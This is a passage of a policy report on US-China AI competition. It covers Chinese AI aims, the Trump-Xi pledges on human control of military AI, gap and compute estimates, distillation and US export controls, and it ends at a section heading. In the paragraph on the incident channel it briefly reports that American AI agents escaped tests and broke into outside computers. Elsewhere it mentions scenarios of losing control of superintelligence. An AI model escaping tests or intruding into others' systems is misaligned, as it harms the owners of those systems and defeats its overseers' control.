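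The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, as concern about advanced AI spread through the U.S. government, officials in 2021 and 2022 moved from worrying about misuse by anyone to worrying about China in particular. Some came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would keep the advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters, who wrote that Biden's senior staff privately calculated every move to stop China from reaching AGI first.

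Under Trump, officials such as David Sacks used the same story to argue for selling American technology widely instead of withholding it, so the story is little help in choosing between those policies. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

This history shows that many people who warned of a Chinese race stood to gain from the warning, but they could still be right. Rendall and colleagues think some of them believe what they say and others may be exaggerating deliberately. They compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information inflated a foreign threat. Altman's 2017 claim matters more than the general pattern because it was specific enough for officials to check.

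Critics of the race narrative have backers too. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. But it also funded work at two of the research organisations that, according to Transformer's article, helped persuade Biden's officials to hold China back. Transformer was therefore criticising people its own funder had supported, so the article is harder to dismiss as the funder's view.

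### A race without a finish line

Even a government that wanted to race might gain little by winning. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the idea of a race that the United States must win at all costs. The AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, which clearly ended when astronauts reached the Moon. Arbel and Tokson see no such endpoint in AI. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson write that if officials have that in mind, they owe voters an open debate about it.

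They also argue that a leader in AI helps its rivals advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods private, but the release proved to competitors that the approach worked and showed them where to put their effort. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice.

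This argument also suggests why China might choose not to race. If a follower can learn within months which methods work, it can let American companies pay for the failed experiments and spend its own money on putting AI to use. That would be sensible for a government that expects AI to improve gradually, but dangerous for one that expects a sudden leap.

The main exception to Arbel and Tokson's case is an AI system good enough at AI research to improve itself, which might make a small lead grow instead of shrink. They doubt this would happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still limit progress. They accept that a lead can have benefits, but they want officials to weigh those benefits against the downsides of moving fast, as they do with medicines or chemicals, instead of treating the race as a reason to skip the comparison.

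### What China's plans and spending suggest

Chinese government plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, is the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

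China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but its only commitment is to "explore development paths" towards it. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained from those technologies by using them widely, whether or not they invented them.

Beijing writes these plans to tell local officials and companies what it wants from them, so the plans are good evidence of its economic priorities, though they would not mention a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not appear to be racing, "at any rate in public". But a large secret programme would need many advanced chips, and China's companies are already short of them. Other developers would probably notice if the state took a large share.

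Transformer also points out that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. This is fair evidence about the Chinese state but weaker evidence about Chinese companies, since American companies race one another even though Washington has not pooled their chips either.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that their companies want AGI. Transformer replies that they invest a fraction of what American companies do, noting that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company and Microsoft is a giant. Alibaba, which is much larger than Zhipu, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies still spend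 far more, but Chinese companies are investing enough to show that they are competing.

Low spending can also result from a lack of money and chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scaling up models when they have fewer chips and less capital. This explains their conduct but does not show what they would do if they had the chips. American export controls therefore make China's intentions harder to judge, because companies that lack the chips to race behave much like companies that have no wish to.

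Chinese scientists also disagree more than American ones about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that larger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's leading prize, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A Chinese promise to pursue AGI may therefore mean years of work on robots, rather than the bigger models and data centres that people in San Francisco usually have in mind.

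State spending and military buying fit either account, because a government could have reasons for both without expecting AI to outthink people. In 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it would want its own chips for cars, phones and ordinary data centres anyway. Chinese military units have published tenders for systems based on DeepSeek's models. An army that buys existing models for drones and planning is seeking an advantage over other armies, as the American military is.

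Outsiders would learn more if Beijing placed new restrictions on Chinese technology. By May 2026 it had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. American opponents of broad cloud controls also cite reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to China's best models. Rendall and colleagues argue that no race is under way, partly because they see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. That part of their argument would be weaker if Beijing closed off its best models.

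But governments restrict technology for many reasons. Beijing might want to protect its companies' profits or keep hackers from using the models. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, citing military espionage. Restrictions would show that Beijing considers its models strategically valuable, but not that it has a crash programme to build superintelligence.

The public evidence suggests that the Chinese state wants strong AI industries and wide use of AI, and that it tolerates a few companies' pursuit of AGI without putting its full resources behind them. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the race to superintelligence, but "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider contest. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He thinks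 only money and physical limits restrain them.

Ferguson's point about restraint matters even if he is wrong about China's aims, because a country could reach superintelligence by improving its products every year, without racing. China's apparent lack of urgency is a good argument that the United States could slow down without immediately losing. It is a weaker argument for selling China more chips, because the case for controls depends on what China could do with the chips, and China's aims may change.

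### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese and American summaries both included this point. Little further cooperation followed for 18 months.

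Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "protocol" and stressed keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, Fudan University in Shanghai said the summit had made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

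At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. CBS News reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

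Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards, and at the White House he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

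Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on a rule for military AI that bars major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump told reporters that the two sides would put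 some "joint guardrails" in place. He also said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The foreign ministry's summary described no safety mechanism, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. The summary also did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

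| Commitment | Who described it publicly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People control nuclear launch decisions (2024) | Both governments | A way to check compliance |
| Regular dialogue on AI (2026) | Both governments | A duty to decide anything |
| Channel for AI incidents (2026) | Both governments | A public definition of an incident |
| People take part in decisions on major military action (2026) | American officials | A joint text, definitions and monitoring |

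None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither government has announced a penalty for breaking them. The military pledge is broader than the nuclear pledge of 2024 but rests on weaker evidence, because only the American side has described it. The two governments' accounts had already differed in May, when the White House reported agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

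It is also unclear what the military pledge would forbid. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The pledge might let a general approve a whole campaign once and leave thousands of strikes to software, or it might require the general to confirm each one. Even the stricter reading would leave serious dangers, because a tired officer could satisfy it by simply accepting a computer's list of targets.

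Domestic law could strengthen the pledge. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military's use of AI, but Congress has not passed them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

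### Whether a lead brings China to the table

Supporters and critics of an American lead make opposite predictions about these talks. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, and Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing a deal only once China was clearly losing. By contrast, Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that American controls will make a "cornered" China look for ways to pressure the United States, possibly over Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson also expect each side to treat the other's defensive steps as threats.

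American chip controls have not so far stopped China from talking to the United States. In Lima, Xi criticized the export controls at the same meeting where he made the nuclear pledge. In 2026 he went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Cancelling would have had a precedent, since China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

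Export controls may have drawn China into negotiations. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judges that in May Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that in November Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral" of controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so.

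But China joined the talks to bargain over the controls, not to make AI safer. Although the mood in Shenzhen was friendly, China's commerce ministry had warned days earlier of countermeasures against the new chip rule, and Beijing could again ban exports of minerals that American industry needs. So far, Rhodium's prediction that China would look for leverage has been more accurate than the idea that pressure would make it abandon talks.

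Chip controls could produce a safety agreement only if Washington offered to relax them in return. Bessent has kept the two subjects separate, saying that competition has nothing to do with the military pledge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also thinks it may help to discuss chips at separate meetings. Separate talks make small agreements easier because neither side has to settle the chip dispute first, but they give China less reason to accept safety rules it dislikes.

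Being ahead can also make a country less willing to negotiate. The Straits Times reported in November that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for more coordination. Anthropic's prediction is about how the trailing country would behave, but an agreement also requires the leading country's consent.

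The United States also led in AI under Biden, and his officials pressed China for months to discuss nuclear arms. A lead by itself therefore neither stops a president from negotiating nor makes him do so. Xi also gives up little by embracing rules on AI. Limits on the most advanced AI would hold back American companies first, so a Chinese leader could favour such limits out of real concern about safety, a wish to catch up, or both.

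The agreements of 2024 and 2026 do not show which of the two predictions is right, because they required so little of either side. The two states could agree to a dialogue, an emergency line and an unmonitored pledge whether the American lead was three months or three years. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, so both have a reason to share some safety methods whoever is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with its Cold War rivals about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

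### What would settle the two disputes

China's aims would become much clearer if its developers had plenty of chips. The chip shortage was not what had kept them from racing if they used most of the extra computing power to serve customers and improve products for factories, hospitals and offices. If they put most of it into ever larger training runs, or if the state took it for a single national project, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account would no longer fit the evidence. Washington is unlikely to let them have that many chips as a deliberate test, but they may get them anyway through smuggling, licensed sales and improvements in Chinese chips.

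Whether Beijing lets its researchers publish would be another useful sign. Governments that raced to build nuclear weapons stopped their scientists from publishing. Chinese developers still publish model weights and technical papers, which would be odd if China were secretly racing. If DeepSeek and Alibaba suddenly stopped disclosing how their best models work, that would be more worrying than another speech about AGI.

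The talks need to test whether each government will make a real concession, such as letting foreign inspectors check that its largest training runs stay below an agreed size. If China refused when the American lead was short and accepted once the lead had grown, that would give real support to Anthropic's prediction. If China accepted only after Washington had relaxed its chip controls, the evidence would favor the critics.

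The incident channel offers an earlier and less demanding test of cooperation. The next time American AI agents escape a test and break into other people's computers, the US government will have to decide whether to tell China before the press reports it. Bessent told CNBC in November that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their own systems had broken into outside computers that year. If either government warned the other early about an accident of its own, that would be better evidence of cooperation than anything the two presidents have announced so far.

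## How large the lead is and whether it can last

In late 2026 the best American models were roughly six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic hopes to stretch the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Whether that is possible, and what the leader could do with the extra time, depend on chips, copying and how quickly an advantage in software turns into power.

### Estimates of the gap

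Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests, jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method but runs its own tests, some of them private. In April 2026 CAISI found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. The gap in cyber tasks was only four months.

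Much depends on the choice of test. These are some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
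| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score so close to perfect in mathematics that the test can no longer distinguish them. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the other two. Private tests are better evidence because developers can train on published ones, by accident or on purpose. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

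*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure is hard to convert into time because 3% could be a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on the test.

The same problem arose in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models at designing web pages on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the frontier at tasks such as exploiting software flaws. Both results can be right, because web design and hacking are different skills.

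Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines tests into its own index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the index in July, behind two American models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The firm has changed its method, so these results do not show how fast the gap grew. Ahmed thinks the gap may reach nine months, partly because of release delays that the article links to new chip controls.

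Analysts also measure the gap in time, either backwards, as how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, or forwards, as how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months and eight index points since January 2026. But it also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The backward measure gives a shorter gap when the leader has just made a jump.

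All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average because American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Relative computing power

The American lead in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans that projects Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The analysis uses total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American advantage, and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle, which reduce it.

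80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The gap between the two sides is therefore smaller in the compute they can use than in the compute they make.

Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightened its restrictions. ChinaTalk estimates that the top American developers now have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack estimated that the United States had nine times as much as China. The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of companies.

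The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, calculates that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, so something other than chips must be helping Chinese developers narrow the gap.

### How followers catch up

A developer with few chips can try to catch up by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods or training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that it has a chance of overtaking the leader only if it invents better methods itself. Each of these routes closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a published paper cuts the computing power everyone needs for training to a tenth, a company with 11 times as many chips as a rival still has 11 times the effective computing power.

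Publishing model weights has a similar effect. Chinese developers have published most of their best models, so American companies can study the models' efficient designs and run them on far more chips.

Waiting helps the follower more than the leader. American developers pay high prices for automatically scored practice tasks, which they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer the same tasks more widely and at much lower prices some months later. A Chinese company can then get similar training for less money.

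Hiring has so far favoured the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. But even one researcher who moves can pass on knowledge that took the leader a year to gain.

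Espionage could close the gap at once. If a spy stole an American model's weights for China, the United States would regain its lead only with its next model. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage brief.

### Distillation

American companies now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets Chinese developers copy some of the resulting skills without repeating the trial and error of reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

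On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Anthropic reported the same month that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and attributed more than 151 million of them to Alibaba.

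Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls the technique widely accepted.

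Distillation is legal, and developers in many countries use it. The American complaint is about the fraudulent accounts and the breach of terms of service, which restrict using a model's outputs to build competing models.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies included support for distillation in a plan for AI in manufacturing, though Reuters found no official instruction to distil American models.

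The review strongly supports the claim that the practice is common, but it says less about the best Chinese models because most of the projects Reuters describes trained smaller ones. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

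IFP estimates that China's shortage of compute should set it back 13 months, but that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. 80,000 Hours compares this to having four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. By contrast, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that the outputs of frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese developers had used Claude for and judged the effect very mixed.

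American developers now hide their models' full reasoning from users and look for accounts used to harvest it. These measures protect coding skills least, because a coding agent's commands usually run on the customer's machine. A competitor using the agent can still record the commands, test whether the finished code works and train on the successes.

Copying may also keep a company in second place. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that by copying Claude, ByteDance could at best keep closing the gap and would find it hard to pull ahead.

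### How leaders pull away

Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, which get more out of every chip. Revenue also helps the leader because it pays for the next generation of chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

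These advantages would grow if AI did most AI research, since a company with more chips could run more automated researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up one company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how much of a lead automated research has produced.

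### An illustration of how long a compute advantage lasts

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held, developers could match this year's model next year with about a sixth of the compute.

Suppose an American company trains a model today with all its compute, a Chinese rival has one eleventh as much, and both companies get every new method at the same time. The rival can match the model once methods are 11 times as efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, that takes log 11 / log 6 = 1.34 years, or about 16 months.

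Other assumptions give these waiting times, in months:

| American compute advantage | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 11 times | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| 16 times | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| 25 times | 35 | 22 | 17 |

If secrecy keeps each new method from the rival for six months, the wait in the main example grows from 16 months to 22. If the rival doubles its compute every year, the wait falls to about 12 months. If distillation helps the rival as much as quadrupling its chips, the wait falls to about seven months, the same as the average gap Epoch AI measures. The match is encouraging but proves little, because many other combinations of assumptions would also give seven months.

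The calculation shows that the rival needs 16 months to match one American model. By then, the American company will have used the same new methods to build a better one, so the rival remains 16 months behind as long as both companies' compute stays the same. Faster progress shortens the time needed to match a given model, but it also makes each month of lead worth more.

### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

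In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. But in December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

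Chinese developers probably have enough chips for a training run of that size. It would take 100 days on about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. China had compute equal to 231,000 H100s in October 2025, according to the data that Abecassis and colleagues use. Chinese developers may lack the methods, however, and enough spare chips to discover them.

Kaplan's figures for pretraining loss support the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902. But they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Most of the improvement must have come after pretraining. It need not have come from better methods alone, since reinforcement learning also uses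 a great deal of compute.

If methods matter most, a lead lasts only as long as they stay secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that when many developers can easily copy a breakthrough, others soon catch up. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account therefore weakens the idea that a country leads simply by training bigger models, but fits the idea that it leads by running more experiments, if it can keep the results secret.

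### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. The answer depends partly on what one expects AI to become. Amadori and colleagues describe three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first to build superintelligence overpowers everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but does not overturn military power, so a lead is mainly an economic asset. Many experts hedge between the three.

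A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only under the dominance doctrine. For that to happen, AI must first speed up AI research so much that the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader must then use that advantage to build overwhelming weapons, and use or threaten to use them with little harm to itself.

So far the lead has not kept growing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can answer that they expect the lead to keep growing only once AI does nearly all AI research by itself, and past trends cannot rule that out.

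Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects China to follow closely even if an American company builds superintelligence. *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, a Lowy Institute essay by Sam Roggeveen, quotes his view that the United States would struggle to keep a monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were immediately decisive. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Washington did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. But Roggeveen adds that the order in which countries got the bomb would have mattered enormously during the Second World War, so a lead is worth more to a country already fighting for its survival.

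Nuclear weapons are also the main obstacle to turning better AI into domination. James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect these weapons, and an attacker that overcame them would still need to destroy nearly every warhead. If a country had 600 warheads, a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, enough to destroy several cities. The defender would also be using its own AI, perhaps only a year behind the attacker's, to hide its forces.

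Fearon's argument is a strong reply to the claim that a lead of months would let one country rule the world. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that a lead would bring serious advantages short of nuclear war, such as better hacking, intelligence and conventional weapons.

### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first with a technology matters most, even in ordinary competition. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shift the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy. That spread takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors.

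Around 1900 Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers across more of its economy.

If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead is short compared with the decades that adoption takes. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that fits Ding's view, in which China accepts weaker models for now but builds them into factories, robots and drones sooner. Qian warns, however, that many accounts of Chinese success mistake official ambitions for achievements. The Chinese government aims for 70% adoption by 2027, but that target is not evidence of what its companies have done.

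Ding's historical examples may also be a poor guide to how software spreads. Factories needed new buildings and trained workers to use electricity well, whereas an army can install a new hacking tool in an afternoon. Anthropic expects governments to put some military abilities to use within weeks. AI agents might also do some of the adoption work themselves, such as rewriting old programs or training staff. Those agents need chips to run on, so the American advantage in compute matters for adoption as well as training.

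### Observations that would settle these questions

The campaign against distillation is the best available test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. If the cut lasts and IFP is right, the gap should grow by about six months as the copied material becomes outdated. If the gap stays near seven months through 2027, distillation mattered less than American officials believe. Tighter chip controls will make the result harder to interpret, because they could widen the gap on their own.

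If automated research is producing a runaway lead, the gap should grow with each generation of models even while relative compute stays the same. Evaluators would need to test unreleased models to detect this, because a company that was pulling away might keep its best models private.

Evidence about nuclear forces would be mostly secret, but governments would probably react in ways outsiders could see. Fearon's confidence in countermeasures would seem less justified if countries with missile submarines began building far more missiles or changing how they deployed the submarines, and officials cited AI detection as the reason.

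Testing Ding's argument means measuring what people do with AI instead of how well models score. If Chinese factories and hospitals improved faster than American ones while using older models, that would strongly support him. But being first would matter more than he thinks if American forces or companies repeatedly gained a lasting advantage in the few months before China matched a new model.

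## How export controls pursue the lead and what they have achieved

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, but the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months. The controls have also never been fully tested, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent many of the restricted chips abroad, apparently legally.

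### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology, and companies need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. The most important entries for AI cover advanced chips, the servers that contain them and chipmaking machines. The bureau can tighten or loosen these controls without changing the list if it changes how it reviews licence applications. It refuses almost all applications under a presumption of denial and grants almost all under a presumption of approval. Exporters cannot predict the outcome when the bureau reviews applications case by case.

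Officials decide which chips to control mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. Exporters need a licence to send China a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

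Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how quickly it can run a trained model. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of only 2,368 but faster memory than the H100, so it is poor for training but good for running models for users.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would miss them. Washington therefore relies on "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US law to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or machines, as almost every advanced chip factory does. A covered chip stays covered inside a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026). For example, a Malaysian company that puts a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip into a server needs an American licence to sell that server to a buyer in Shanghai, even though the chip has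 never been in the United States.

Foreign companies mostly obey US export controls because losing American technology would hurt them more than losing a Chinese customer. Washington also sought help from other governments in restricting chipmaking machines, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

The Entity List covers organisations instead of products. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it, often even with ordinary goods. The government added Huawei in 2019. A listed company can try to buy through a new firm unknown to officials, so the bureau also applies a test based on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

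### Tightening under Biden

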